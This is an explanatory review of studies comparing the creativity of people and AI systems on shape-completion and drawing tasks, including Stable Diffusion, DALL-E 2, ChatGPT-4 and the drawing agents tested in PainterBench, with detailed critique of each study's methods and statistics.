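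Automated scoring does not always favor AI either. In *Image-generation models exhibited higher perceptual similarity but lower originality compared to humans* (2025), Liu, Kay and colleagues gave incomplete shapes from the same test to people, a DALL-E model and Stable Diffusion. They scored more than 6,000 drawings with AuDrA, one of the two tools in *Pencils to Pixels*, and this time people scored higher than the models.

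The generators' settings may explain the reversal, since Liu and colleagues found that the models were sensitive to them. Stable Diffusion ran in image-to-image mode, which starts from the given picture plus an amount of noise the user chooses, instead of from pure noise. A small amount leaves something close to the bare fragment, with little of the ink that raises AuDrA scores, and a large amount can erase the fragment. AuDrA could therefore rank the same model high or low depending on the noise setting.

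### High ratings and narrow sets

Measures of variety favored people more consistently than ratings did. An expert sorted the drawings in *Pencils to Pixels* into 253 subject categories. The adults' drawings covered nearly 50% of the categories, the children's about 30% and DALL-E 2's about 18%. Adults drew gravestones, musical themes and leisure activities, while children drew rockets, ghosts and ice cream. Many of DALL-E 2's images showed abstract shapes, figures or faces.

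The size of the adults' lead is uncertain because the groups being compared had different numbers of drawings. Nath and colleagues define the percentage separately for each subgroup, and the adults formed one group with 444 drawings, while each DALL-E 2 prompt had 150. A larger set usually covers more categories even if its makers are no more inventive. A fair comparison would use random samples of equal size.

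The team also measured flexibility, or how much one participant's three drawings differed in subject. DALL-E 2's images don't come from individual participants, so the researchers randomly grouped them into sets of three, one for each shape, all from the same prompt. Most adults scored above 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. Many of the youngest children scored below 1 because they drew the same thing for every shape. DALL-E 2's sets were also inflexible with the style-only prompt, but significantly more flexible with the everyday-object prompt.

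In the alien-animal study, a prompt that asked for creativity improved the ratings but reduced the variety of the images. Maltese and colleagues used CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors, to measure how far each drawing was from the center of its group. People's drawings were the most spread out, followed by the plain-prompt images. The images from the creativity prompt, which had the highest ratings, were the most alike.

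In the same study, people's drawings contained more themes on average than the plain-prompt images (8.0 against 6.8), but not significantly more than the creativity-seeking images. The plain-prompt images combined their themes in slightly more unusual ways than people's drawings did, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

### Naming a picture instead of drawing one

In *Artificial Creativity?*, Grassini and Koivisto (2024) tested how people and ChatGPT-4 interpret images, without asking them to draw. Their task, the Figural Interpretation Quest, shows an ambiguous abstract figure and asks for two interpretations that differ as much as possible in meaning. They gave four figures to people, who had 30 seconds for each, and to ChatGPT-4 in October 2023, shortly after it began accepting images. The analysis covered 246 people and 247 separate chat sessions.

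People usually answered in a single word, so the researchers told ChatGPT-4 to write one, two or three words in the same proportions as people did. This kept raters from rewarding the chatbot for longer answers. Grassini and Koivisto acknowledge that this instruction may also have put ChatGPT-4 at a disadvantage by fitting the task to human habits.

Eleven psychology students rated each interpretation from 0 to 2 without knowing its source. People averaged 0.738 and ChatGPT-4 averaged 0.632. ChatGPT-4 scored higher on flexibility, the distance in meaning between the two interpretations, with 0.934 against 0.899 for people. One person's "necklace" and "bracelet" scored only 0.37 because they are nearly the same idea, while ChatGPT-4's "music note" and "water droplet" scored 1.05.

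Flexibility was a poor proxy for creativity. The two scores correlated at only 0.175 among people and showed no reliable correlation for ChatGPT-4. Two ordinary answers can be far apart in meaning, so a chatbot could lead on flexibility and trail on creativity.

The human lead in creativity also depended heavily on the choice of figures. People led on three of the four, and more than half of their overall advantage came from the fourth. ChatGPT-4 led on the third, where the raters agreed least. The researchers planned to use three raters but added eight more after the first three agreed poorly. Even with eleven, agreement (measured by intraclass correlation) ranged from 0.35 to 0.75 across the four figures.

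The human answers came from an earlier data collection, and the recruitment numbers match those of Koivisto and Grassini's 2023 test of uses for everyday objects. If these were the same people, they scored lower than the chatbots on average when thinking up uses for objects but higher than ChatGPT-4 when interpreting figures. Grassini and Koivisto suggest that people have an advantage in tasks that draw on mental imagery and sensory experience, which chatbots lack, but their experiment did not test this. They also offer a simpler explanation. People gave 794 different answers and ChatGPT-4 gave 385, out of almost 2,000 each, so a typical ChatGPT-4 answer appeared about five times in the raters' lists and a typical human answer about two and a half times. Raters may have found the rarer answers more creative.

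A result about interpreting pictures does not carry over directly to making them. Someone who completes a shape fragment has to see what it could become, then compose and draw a picture in which other people can recognize the idea. The Figural Interpretation Quest tests only the first step. This keeps drawing skill from influencing the judges, but it also means that a high score is no evidence of an ability to draw the idea. In the inpainting test, by contrast, DALL-E 2 produced finished pictures without a separate step for interpreting the fragment, and half the time the fragment played no real part in the picture.

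## How did Stable Diffusion compare with artists and non-artists on the same task?

Rondini and colleagues gave artists, non-artists and Stable Diffusion the same twelve abstract shapes and had one panel of people rate all the pictures. They used ControlNet, which makes a generator follow the shape. This matters because DALL-E 2 had often ignored the starting fragment in earlier tests. They also ran Stable Diffusion with and without an idea taken from a human participant, which shows how much its score depended on that idea.

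Artists' drawings got the highest ratings, followed by non-artists' drawings and then the generator's pictures made with a human idea (the Human-Inspired condition). The pictures made without a human idea (the Self-Guided condition) were rated far lower. The team concluded that image generators can be creative under guidance but do not reach the human level alone. The data support the ranking much better than they support a general conclusion about AI, because the team tested one model from 2023 and gave it no means of coming up with ideas.

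### How the people and the generator worked

The project began at a 2024 workshop organized by the foundation of La Fura dels Baus, a Catalan theater company. The source is *Human creativity still surpasses “creative” generative AI, according to recent research* (2026), a news release from IDIBELL, the biomedical institute near Barcelona where several of the researchers work.

The researchers took six shapes from the Test of Creative Imagery Abilities (TCIA) and made six new ones. Participants saw the shapes in random order. They had 45 seconds to look at each one and imagine as many pictures from it as they liked. They then listed their ideas, chose one, and had up to two minutes to draw it on a sheet that already showed the shape.

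This task is harder and vaguer than the original TCIA, in which Jankowska and Karwowski set no time limit and asked for unusual ideas. Rondini and colleagues did not ask for unusual ideas, so their human scores are weak evidence of how people would do on the standard test.

The researchers chose Stable Diffusion because earlier studies, which had not examined creativity, had found diffusion models the best at imitating human sketches. They used Stable Diffusion XL Base 1.0 (SDXL), which Stability AI released in 2023, and fine-tuned it with LoRA on the participants' drawings so that its pictures would resemble quick pencil sketches.

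The generator made each picture from a shape, supplied through ControlNet, and the prompt "Children monochromatic [idea] drawing". In the Human-Inspired condition, a program replaced "[idea]" with an idea picked at random from the participants' answers, such as "whale", "bridge" or "camping tent". In the Self-Guided condition, it left "[idea]" blank.

Suppose the shape is a semicircle. A person might think of a hill, an umbrella and a turtle, decide that the turtle is the most fun, and draw it. The Human-Inspired generator might receive the semicircle with the word "whale" and have to fit a whale around the curve. The Self-Guided generator would receive the semicircle and a request for a children's drawing, with no subject specified.

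The team says the ideas were chosen at random and does not mention matching them to shapes. The program may therefore have paired an idea with a shape that had not inspired it, which would make a natural-looking picture harder to produce.

### How the raters scored the pictures

The final set had 1,000 pictures, after the team removed any that contained color, text or the garbled lettering that generators often produce. The 255 raters, recruited through Prolific, had an average age of 38. Each rated 120 pictures, split evenly among the four categories, and each picture received at least 30 ratings.

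Nobody told the raters that a machine had made some of the pictures, and they believed they were looking at simple pencil drawings. The team also ran a Turing-style test on a subset of the pictures, asking people to tell human drawings from generated ones, and reports that the generator passed. Prejudice against AI is therefore an unlikely reason for the generator's low scores.

Raters scored every picture from 1 to 7 on liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics, and curiosity and interest. Vividness and originality come from the TCIA. The team added the other three scales and dropped the TCIA's third, transformativeness. It then combined the five ratings into a creativity score using factor analysis, which estimates what the ratings have in common and weights each one by how closely it follows that common part.

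### The ranking

The published paper and the November 2025 preprint rank the categories in the same order of creativity but report different numbers. Each coefficient below is the gap between a category's creativity score and the artists' score, in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between raters. The preprint reports the gaps as positive numbers, but the table shows them as negative for easier comparison.

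| Category | Pictures rated | Gap to artists, published | Gap to artists, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | 283 | | |
| Non-artists | 265 | −0.35 | −0.42 |
| Human-Inspired | 230 | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| Self-Guided | 222 | −0.83 | −0.97 |

All these gaps are statistically significant (p < .001). The coefficients are most useful when compared with one another. The Self-Guided pictures trailed the artists' pictures by more than twice as much as the non-artists' pictures did.

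Adding a human idea to the prompt closed about half of the gap between Stable Diffusion and the artists. The improvement, about 0.40, was larger than the 0.35 gap between artists and non-artists. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the two conditions were otherwise the same, so the idea caused the difference.

Non-artists scored only 0.07 higher than the Human-Inspired pictures. This difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .052), but that does not prove the two groups are equal. On the separate scales, non-artists scored significantly higher on originality, aesthetics and curiosity, but not on liking or vividness.

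Pictures based on people's ideas scored lower on originality than people's drawings. The one- or two-word prompts gave only the subject of each idea. A prompt like "bridge" left out any twist its author had in mind, so the generator had to supply one.

When the team compared all human drawings with all generated pictures, the gap was −0.45. This is close to the gap between the average of the two human groups (about 0.17 below the artists) and the average of the two AI conditions (0.63 below). The overall gap therefore depends on the mix of categories, and a larger share of artists or of Self-Guided pictures would have widened it without any change in the model's ability.

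The starting shape affected the ratings, but too little to change the order of the categories. Raters also filled in a 14-item questionnaire about how strongly they respond to art. Those who scored in the upper half gave higher ratings overall but ranked the categories in the same order.

The differences between the two versions of the paper look technical. The gaps in the published version are all about 85% as large as those in the preprint, as one would expect if the scale of the creativity score had changed. The scale could have changed when the team refitted the factor analysis between versions with an additional set of ratings by GPT-4o.

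The p-value for non-artists against Human-Inspired pictures changed more, from .198 in Rondini and colleagues' preprint to .052 in the journal. The preprint may have included a correction for multiple comparisons that the published analysis left out. Four groups make six possible pairs, and testing all six raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. Tukey's method, a standard correction, turns an uncorrected p of .052 into about .21, which is close to the preprint's value.

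### Why the team thinks people did better

Rondini and colleagues contrast their task with verbal tests, on which language models often beat the average person. They argue that verbal tests reward producing many varied and detailed ideas, which computing power and huge training sets make easy. Verbal tests also give precise instructions, which suit language models, whereas an abstract shape provides neither words nor a clear goal. People tend to be more original with shapes than with words because shapes don't call up the same familiar associations.

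Silvia Rondini, the study's first author, told Nautilus magazine that two lines or a semicircle gives the model no "semantic anchor" from which to reach a new idea. A person can see a turtle in a semicircle by using memory and experience. In her explanation, the human idea in the prompt replaces that interpretation.

The researchers also argue that human creativity evolved as a way to cope with an unpredictable world and depends on a body interacting with its surroundings. In their view, image generators have only statistical associations from their training data, so a prompt has to provide the connection to the world that they lack.

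The experiment supports the claim that SDXL did badly without an idea. It did not test the claim about bodies and evolution, since no condition varied either one. However, most of the drawing agents that Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender tested scored above the human mean on creativity when given a shape and no human idea. Those agents are not image generators, but they show that a system without a body can turn an abstract shape into a picture that people rate as creative.

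IDIBELL's publicity went further than the evidence. It announced that "AI creativity is a myth" in image generation and described the evaluators as unanimous, but GPT-4o's ratings did not distinguish human drawings from generated ones overall when it had no human examples to guide it. Rondini was more careful in the Nautilus interview. She was surprised by how close the guided generator came to ordinary people, and said she would have liked a wider gap to make "a full statement that they're not creative".

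### The limits the team acknowledges

One of the two limits the published paper names is that the team tested only Stable Diffusion, not newer multimodal models that can make images. Those models are closed, so outsiders cannot fine-tune them on human sketches or attach ControlNet to them. The team could have put human drawings in the prompt as examples, but that would have guided the process it wanted to observe.

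The need to match the look of human sketches is a reasonable explanation for choosing SDXL, but it excluded the strongest models, so the study cannot show how they would perform. PainterBench avoided this problem by having models draw with simple black strokes of fixed width, which ensured a similar style without fine-tuning.

The other limit is that SDXL's training data, which are secret, may have included the TCIA shapes, since the test dates from 2015. The researchers consider this unlikely to matter because six of the twelve shapes were new and the prompts never mentioned the test. Exposure would also be more likely to help the model than to hurt it, so it cannot explain why people did better.

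### An old generator told to draw like a child

SDXL was almost three years old when the paper appeared in March 2026. The result is good evidence about SDXL as the researchers set it up, but it cannot establish their conclusion that "current" image generators fall short.

A newer generator that mainly renders better would probably not have changed the result. The Human-Inspired pictures came from the same old model and nearly matched non-artists, so SDXL could draw well enough once it had a subject. This argument applies less to newer systems that combine an image generator with a language model. Even in 2024, when Maltese and colleagues had GPT-4 write the prompts for DALL-E 2, the two models together tied with people on the originality of their alien animals.

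The prompt also put Stable Diffusion at a disadvantage by asking for a children's drawing, since nobody told the human participants to draw like children. The word "children" probably helped to produce simple line drawings, but it could have made them look clumsier and lowered their ratings for liking and aesthetics. A generator could also treat "Children monochromatic drawing" as a request for a drawing of children.

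Both AI conditions used the same word, so it cannot easily explain why one did so much worse than the other. The Human-Inspired pictures trailed the non-artists' by only 0.07, so even a small handicap from the word might have hidden a tie or a slight lead. They trailed the artists' by 0.43, which is more than the difference between artists and non-artists, and it is hard to believe that one word had that large an effect.

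Restraining SDXL's style was reasonable for a fair comparison, because otherwise the model might have produced polished illustrations, and raters might have rewarded the polish instead of the idea. But a phrase such as "simple pencil sketch" would have restrained the style without asking for a child's work.

ControlNet may also have put Stable Diffusion at a disadvantage. It learns from pictures paired with outlines or similar guides, so a guide with only a couple of lines can push the generator toward a sparse picture. A setting controls the strength of this effect, and a different value could have changed the scores. Liu and colleagues found that generators were sensitive to their settings in a similar drawing test.

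Fine-tuning on the participants' drawings could have helped or hurt SDXL. It gave the model examples of how people had responded to the same shapes. If SDXL had reproduced an even mixture of the artists' and non-artists' work, it should have scored midway between them, about 0.17 below the artists. The Human-Inspired pictures scored 0.43 below the artists, and the Self-Guided pictures 0.83 below. Xim Cerdá-Company, who co-led the study, similarly told IDIBELL that the model did poorly even though it had trained on people's creative work.

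But LoRA training on a few hundred sketches mostly teaches a model what the sketches have in common, such as thin lines and empty backgrounds, rather than the differences that make a drawing original. Fine-tuning may therefore have given SDXL the plain look of the human drawings without their ideas, and made its pictures more like the typical sketch. A comparison with SDXL before fine-tuning would show which effect was larger.

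### No step for having ideas

The most serious objection concerns the Self-Guided condition, where people listed ideas and picked one but the generator had no such stage. It made each picture in a single run, from a prompt that named no subject and did not ask it to interpret the shape. The shape constrained where the generator should put lines, whereas people were invited to imagine something from it.

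The study evaluated both ideation and execution in people, but only execution in the Self-Guided generator, because the researchers had not built anything that could come up with ideas. Cerdá-Company's statement to IDIBELL that the study evaluated the imaginative process from ideation to execution is therefore true only for the people.

Being able to choose among several ideas can improve a drawing. If a person's ideas vary in quality along a normal curve, someone who lists five and always recognizes the best one will, on average, draw an idea 1.16 standard deviations better than someone who picks at random. The participants probably benefited less than this, because nobody told them to choose their most creative idea. But the Human-Inspired generator received a randomly chosen idea and didn't benefit at all, which may account for some of the non-artists' lead on originality.

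An experimenter could add this stage without any human ideas in at least two ways, neither of which the study included. A language model that accepts images could list twenty things the shape might become and choose one for the generator to draw. Or the generator could make ten pictures from each shape and another model could pick the best.

The study also had no control to test whether the ideas needed to come from people. The researchers attribute the gain from Human-Inspired prompts to human guidance. But adding "whale" to the prompt not only supplied a person's idea, it also gave the generator a subject where it had none. A whale taken from a dictionary might have worked just as well. Nath and colleagues' experiment with DALL-E 2 suggests that it could, since merely asking for an everyday object or scene closed most of that model's gap to adults.

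Rondini and colleagues can reply that the missing stage is their point. They wanted to know how independently an image generator works, and Rondini told Nautilus that technical ability should not be confused with creativity. The human participants were not told to be creative either, but they still produced ideas. On this view, anyone who adds a language model to supply the ideas concedes that the image generator cannot produce them by itself.

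That reply defends only the claim that SDXL with a bare prompt does not interpret a shape as a person does. It does not extend to AI in general, because a second AI system could supply the idea, and the team never tried any source of ideas other than people. The Self-Guided result is therefore close to a lower bound on the visual creativity SDXL could show.

### What the creativity score measured

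Liking and aesthetics partly reward drawing skill, so including them in the creativity score may have favored the artists, though the five ratings were almost interchangeable. A single factor explained about 82% of the variance in the human ratings. Principal component analysis, a related method, gave 85%, compared with the roughly 20% expected from five unrelated scales. Raters seem to have formed one overall impression of each picture and used it for all five ratings. The questions always came in the same order, so an answer about liking could also have influenced the answers after it.

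This makes it less certain that the scores measure creativity, but it has little effect on the ranking. The four categories came in the same order on every scale, including originality, so the ranking does not depend on how the researchers weighted the scales. Removing liking would also have hurt the generator, because its Human-Inspired pictures came closest to the non-artists' pictures on liking and vividness.

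We can be less confident that raters judged originality separately from appeal, because the two ratings were closely linked. The originality scores may partly reflect which pictures people enjoyed.

The score also leaves out effectiveness, since no scale measured whether a picture was recognizable or made sense. Without transformativeness, no scale measured what the drawer had done with the shape either. A Self-Guided picture could have scored low because it was dull, was meaningless, or left the shape almost untouched, and the ratings don't show which. These problems need different fixes, since a better prompt might make a picture less dull and a different ControlNet setting might make the model use the shape more.

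### Counting drawings and the people who made them

Rondini and colleagues report that people made 660 drawings, 324 by artists and 312 by non-artists. These add up to 636, or twelve drawings for each of the 53 participants. A total of 660 would fit 55 participants, so it may include two people whom the team later excluded. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the ratings cover only 548 human drawings.

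The number of human drawings fell from 636 to 548, and the only stated reason for removing pictures is that they contained text, pseudo-text or color. If people had used words as part of a joke or a sign, this rule could have removed some inventive drawings and made the human scores slightly too low. It also removed some of the generator's failed pictures, which had garbled lettering. Both effects would have favored the generator, so they do not undermine the finding that people scored higher.

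Drawings by the same person are also not independent. Each artist contributed about ten of the rated drawings, and someone especially good at this task would get higher ratings on all ten. The team recorded who made each drawing, but the main text lists only the rated item and the rater as random effects, the terms that let a statistical model account for repeated measurements. A model without a term for the person who made each drawing treats the artists' 283 drawings as independent evidence, although only 27 people made them.

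The likely size of the problem can be estimated. A gap of 0.07 with p = .052 implies a standard error of about 0.036, because a p-value of .052 corresponds to a gap 1.94 standard errors wide. If ten drawings by one person correlate at r, the standard error of a group's average should grow by a factor of

√(1 + (10 − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, the factor is about 1.9, so the 0.35 gap between artists and non-artists would shrink from nearly ten standard errors to about five, which is still strong evidence of a difference. In the comparison between non-artists and Human-Inspired pictures, only the non-artists' side involves repeated drawers, so the standard error would grow by a factor of about 1.5 and the p-value would rise from .052 to about .2. Accounting for the drawer would therefore not overturn the ranking, but it would make the non-artists' narrow lead even less certain.

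All 452 AI-generated pictures came from one model, SDXL, which the team had fine-tuned in one way and run with two versions of a prompt. Thousands more pictures would measure that setup more precisely, but they would not show what SDXL would produce from a different prompt or what another generator would produce from the same shapes.

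## Do the multimodal models of 2026 draw more creatively than people?

PainterBench, by Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, tested drawing agents that had a stage for coming up with an idea, which Stable Diffusion lacked in the study by Rondini and colleagues. Each of 14 multimodal language models received a starting shape, a set of drawing commands and a view of the canvas, and decided how to interpret the shape and when to stop. Raters gave the models' drawings a mean creativity score of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.41 for 300 drawings by people. The people's drawings were rated easier to recognize, at 0.53 against 0.45.

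These averages hide very large differences between models. The best agent beat people on both measures, and the weakest trailed them on both.

### How an agent makes a drawing

A drawing agent never paints pixels directly. It sends written commands, known as tool calls, to a drawing program, which carries them out. One trial in PainterBench runs as follows:

1. The program opens a canvas of 400 by 400 pixels, marked with coordinates, that already shows a black starting shape. The instructions ask for the most original drawing the model can think of and require it to use the shape.
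2. The model sends a command such as "draw lines" with a list of start and end points. A single command can hold many strokes of the same type.
3. The program draws the strokes, puts the starting shape back if anything has covered or erased it, and shows the model the new canvas. The model also receives its three most recent canvases as a strip and a record of its last ten commands.
4. The model adds strokes, erases some, or undoes its last command, and then sees the canvas again.
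5. When it has finished, the model sends a command that ends the trial and gives the drawing a title.

Suppose the shape is a semicircle and the agent decides to draw a turtle. It might draw the head and feet with the ellipse command, see that the head is not attached to the shell, undo the whole command and send corrected coordinates.

The agents had 14 commands, 12 for drawing dots, lines, circles, arcs and other shapes, one for undoing and one for finishing the drawing. Every stroke was black and five pixels wide, and the drawings had no color, text or fill, like the human drawings in the corpus that Patterson and colleagues assembled.

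Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender devised their own commands because language models were trained on a great deal of drawing code, such as the SVG format for web graphics, and a model that writes such code might be reproducing familiar pictures. The unfamiliar commands test whether its creative ability carries over to a new way of working.

Each model drew from 30 shapes, 20 abstract fragments and 10 outlines of familiar objects, and went through the full set five times. This produced 150 drawings per model and 2,100 in all.

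The team recruited 1,254 raters online. Each saw 30 drawings, with twelve people rating each drawing. They answered two five-point questions, one on how creative the idea was and one on whether the drawing showed a recognizable object or scene. Nobody told them that machines had made most of the drawings. The median rater finished in 3 minutes 21 seconds, less than seven seconds per drawing to answer both questions, so the scores reflect first impressions.

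The researchers adjusted for each rater's strictness, averaged the twelve ratings, and rescaled the averages so that the lowest-rated drawing scored 0 and the highest-rated scored 1. A score of 0.56 is therefore 56% of the way from the lowest-rated drawing in the study to the highest-rated. On the original five-point creativity scale, the people averaged 2.39 and the agents about 2.96.

### How far apart the models were

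The table gives each model's average scores. The percentiles are the share of the 300 human drawings that scored below that average.

| Model | Released | Creativity | Percentile | Recognizability | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 0.81 | 99.7 | 0.73 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sept 2026 | 0.71 | 97 | 0.70 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.68 | 97 | 0.44 | 34 |
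| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Aug 2026 | 0.67 | 96 | 0.65 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.61 | 90 | 0.33 | 20 |
| Grok 4.5 | June 2026 | 0.60 | 89 | 0.50 | 42 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Sept 2026 | 0.59 | 89 | 0.55 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.56 | 83 | 0.37 | 24 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Dec 2025 | 0.55 | 83 | 0.30 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.52 | 77 | 0.45 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 0.42 | 57 | 0.39 | 27 |
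| *People* | | *0.41* | | *0.53* | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 0.40 | 52 | 0.32 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 0.37 | 39 | 0.25 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | July 2026 | 0.35 | 36 | 0.33 | 20 |

On average, the agents scored 0.15 higher than people on creativity (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.17), or 0.88 standard deviations. The best and worst models were 0.46 apart, about three times that difference. The average over 14 models therefore depends heavily on which ones the researchers include, and a team that tested only small models could have reported that people draw more creatively.

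The normal-curve estimate that gave the agents as a group a 73% chance of outscoring a random human drawing also works for single models. On the five-point creativity scale, GPT-6 Astra's drawings averaged 3.95 with a standard deviation of 0.34, and the people's averaged 2.39 with a standard deviation of 0.57. The chance that a random drawing by GPT-6 Astra outscored a random human drawing is then

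Φ((3.95 − 2.39) / √(0.34² + 0.57²)) ≈ 0.99

The same calculation gives about 81% for recognizability. It gives 69% for Claude Fable 5, whose average creativity score was higher than those of 77% of the human drawings.

### What the command logs show

GPT-6 Astra got the highest ratings with about six rounds and 47 strokes and shapes per drawing, and it almost never erased or undid anything. Claude Opus 5 averaged 73 rounds and 161 strokes and shapes per drawing and ranked eighth for creativity.

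In one trial, Opus 5 finished drawing a nesting bird early, then spent about 120 more rounds adding rain until it crowded the bird. Opus 5's drawings with more ink tended to score lower on recognizability (a correlation of −0.48) and creativity (−0.21).

Across all the drawings, the number of strokes and shapes correlated with creativity at 0.53, but the average correlation within a single model's drawings was only 0.06. Models that use more strokes and shapes thus tend to draw more creatively, though a given model's more detailed drawings are hardly more creative than its simpler ones.

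The agents rarely revised their drawings, using undo in 23% of trials and the eraser in 9%. Undo had the drawback of removing every stroke in the last command, including the good ones. Seeing the canvas still helped in a side experiment with 240 drawings by GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers' automated scorer gave an average of 0.84 when the model could see the current canvas and 0.77 when it could not.

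Some low scores reflect trouble with the commands more than a lack of ideas. The program rejected about a quarter of Qwen3.5-9B's strokes and shapes because the model wrote the commands incorrectly, and the model carried on without fixing them. Eleven trials ended with almost nothing added to the starting shape, most of them by Qwen3.5-9B or Claude Fable 5. In one of these, Fable 5 started to draw, undid everything and declared the drawing finished.

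### What changed when the researchers changed the task

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender checked how much their results depended on the setup by changing one feature at a time. They ran all these tests on GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Change to the task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG code instead of drawing commands | Creativity | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Dots as the only drawing command | Creativity | 0.59 | 0.51 |
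| No starting shape | Creativity | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Researchers name the subject | Recognizability | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Instruction to draw something a viewer could identify | Recognizability | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| The same instruction plus a worked example | Recognizability | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Luna did somewhat better with SVG code, even though it sometimes wrote a coordinate as an English word such as "ninety", which the program could not use. So the unfamiliar commands probably held the agents back a little. Luna did worse when it was restricted to dots.

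Changing the interface and changing the range of commands both moved the score by about half of the 0.15 gap between agents and people, so the researchers' conclusion that the creativity level does not depend on either is too strong. But Luna stayed above the human average of 0.41 even when it could draw only dots.

Removing the starting shape made no clear difference to the creativity of Luna's drawings, which is odd for a test meant to show what someone makes of a shape. The raters knew that each drawing had begun from a shape, but they didn't rate how well the drawing used it. The experts in *Pencils to Pixels* marked DALL-E 2 down for neglecting the starting fragment, and PainterBench's ratings could easily miss the same fault.

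When the researchers told Luna what to turn each shape into, it had to work out only the composition and the strokes. Its recognizability rose by 0.18, almost to the human average of 0.53. Poor drawing was therefore not the main reason for its low score in the main study.

That result has two possible explanations. Luna may have been unable to come up with a subject it could draw clearly, or it may not have looked for one because the instructions called only for originality. The reworded instruction tested this by leaving the choice of subject to Luna but requiring a drawing that viewers could identify without seeing the title. Recognizability rose by 0.17, nearly as much as when the researchers supplied the subject, so Luna could find suitable subjects when the prompt required them.

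The instruction appeared to help less when the prompt also included a worked example, in which someone turns a circle into a clock face. Each version of the prompt produced only 30 drawings, so the difference between 0.52 and 0.45 may be due to chance.

The researchers report how the rewording and the named subject affected recognizability, but not how they affected creativity. A drawing that is easier to identify might also be more ordinary, and the published results do not show whether this happened with Luna's drawings.

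### Ahead in originality, behind in effectiveness?

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender interpret the results through the standard definition of creativity. They take the higher creativity ratings of the agents' drawings to mean that the drawings are more original than people's, and the lower recognizability to mean that they are less effective. In their view, a model can make its drawings recognizable but aims to do so only when told to, whereas people aim for this without being told.

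This describes GPT-5.6 Luna well, but not the best models. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash received the same instructions as Luna, which did not mention recognizability, and all three scored well above the human average for recognizability. Muse Spark 1.3 scored slightly above that average.

Those four are the newest of the 14 models. The other ten, released by late July 2026, were all below the human average. OpenAI's models went from 0.44 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 0.73 for GPT-6 Astra in September. Four models from three companies are too few to establish a trend, and two are close relatives. Still, the shortfall seems to come from particular models, not from drawing agents in general.

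The sensitivity tests included only Luna, so they provide little evidence about the exceptions. Luna had one of the lowest recognizability scores and often surrounded its main figure with symmetrical ornament, so it had more room to improve with a clearer instruction than GPT-6 Astra did.

The ratings also separated originality from effectiveness less than this interpretation suggests. Creativity and recognizability correlated at 0.61 across the agents' drawings, and at 0.38 on average within a single model's drawings. Raters tended to find a drawing more creative when they could tell what it showed, so the creativity question probably measured some effectiveness along with originality.

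Kim and Runco's formula counts both halves of the definition equally by taking the geometric mean of creativity and recognizability. This gives roughly √(0.56 × 0.45) ≈ 0.50 for the agents and √(0.41 × 0.53) ≈ 0.47 for people, so most of the agents' lead disappears. Seven of the 14 models score above people on this measure, compared with eleven on creativity alone. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna score just below people, while GPT-6 Astra remains far ahead at 0.77. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, because the formula should be applied to each drawing and not to group averages.

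Recognizability is an imperfect measure of effectiveness, because an abstract drawing can be expressive or well composed and still score badly on a question about recognizable objects. The agents chose abstract subjects more often than people did. Words such as "abstract" or "geometric" appeared in 10.6% of the agents' titles but in only 0.7% of the 1,349 human-written titles in the corpus. The agents' titles also used less concrete words on average.

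The raters never saw those titles. When Patterson and colleagues collected the original ratings of the human drawings, they showed each drawing with its maker's description, because many drawings were hard to make out. Hiding the titles could have lowered the scores of both people and agents, and it may have affected the agents more, since a drawing called "Cosmic Clockwork Fish" is harder to understand without its title than one called "a house."

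### How fair was the comparison with people?

PainterBench is a stronger comparison than most because the same raters answered the same questions about the human and AI drawings, without knowing who had made them. Its weakness is that the human drawings came from a mixed corpus, and nobody has reported that professional artists made any of them.

People also started from only a few shapes, which differed from the agents'. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), which used the same corpus, reports that its main set of 11,075 drawings grew out of 14 starting shapes. Two-thirds of PainterBench's human drawings came from that set. The human average would be too low if those shapes happened to be hard and too high if they were easy.

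The drawing conditions probably favored the agents. In Barbot's version of the task, people doodle with a finger on a screen. An agent can draw a perfect circle or a regular polygon by specifying numbers, and it can add fine detail without getting tired. Raters were told to ignore skill, but a rater who spends seven seconds on a drawing may not be able to.

Raters gave higher creativity scores to drawings with more ink, for both agents (correlation 0.40) and people (0.37). Eleven of the 14 models used more ink than the average person, and GPT-6 Astra used nearly twice as much. Ink cannot explain all of GPT-6 Astra's lead, because Claude Opus 5 used almost four times as much ink as people but scored 0.56. Some of the gap between agents and people may still come from how thoroughly they filled the canvas, and the researchers did not compare human and agent drawings with similar amounts of ink.

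The mix of drawings that raters saw could also have affected their ratings. People made only 300 of the 3,000 rated drawings, so if the researchers spread them evenly, a batch of 30 contained about three. The rest were denser, more precise drawings by agents, and a quick human doodle may look worse among those than among other doodles. Batches with equal numbers of human and agent drawings would have reduced any such effect.

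The main comparison of recognizability was fair because neither the people nor the agents were told to make their drawings recognizable. The reworded test was uneven because Luna was asked for an identifiable drawing and people were not. Luna reached 0.52, roughly what people had reached without being asked. People might also have improved if asked.

The percentiles are also mismatched because they compare a model's average over 150 drawings with single drawings by people. People's averages over many drawings would vary much less. For example, if the scores of two drawings by the same person correlate at 0.3, the standard deviation of people's long-run averages would be √0.3, or about 0.55, times that of single drawings.

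The agents' average on the five-point creativity scale was about one human standard deviation above the people's, near the 84th percentile of single drawings. People's long-run averages vary less than single drawings, so the same lead measured against those averages would be about 1 / 0.55 = 1.8 standard deviations, or roughly the 97th percentile. The published percentile therefore probably understates how well the average agent does relative to individual people's average performance.

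The corpus cannot show how many people, if any, could match GPT-6 Astra's average over 150 drawings. The models also repeated ideas from one run to the next, but this did not lower their scores because raters scored each drawing on its own.

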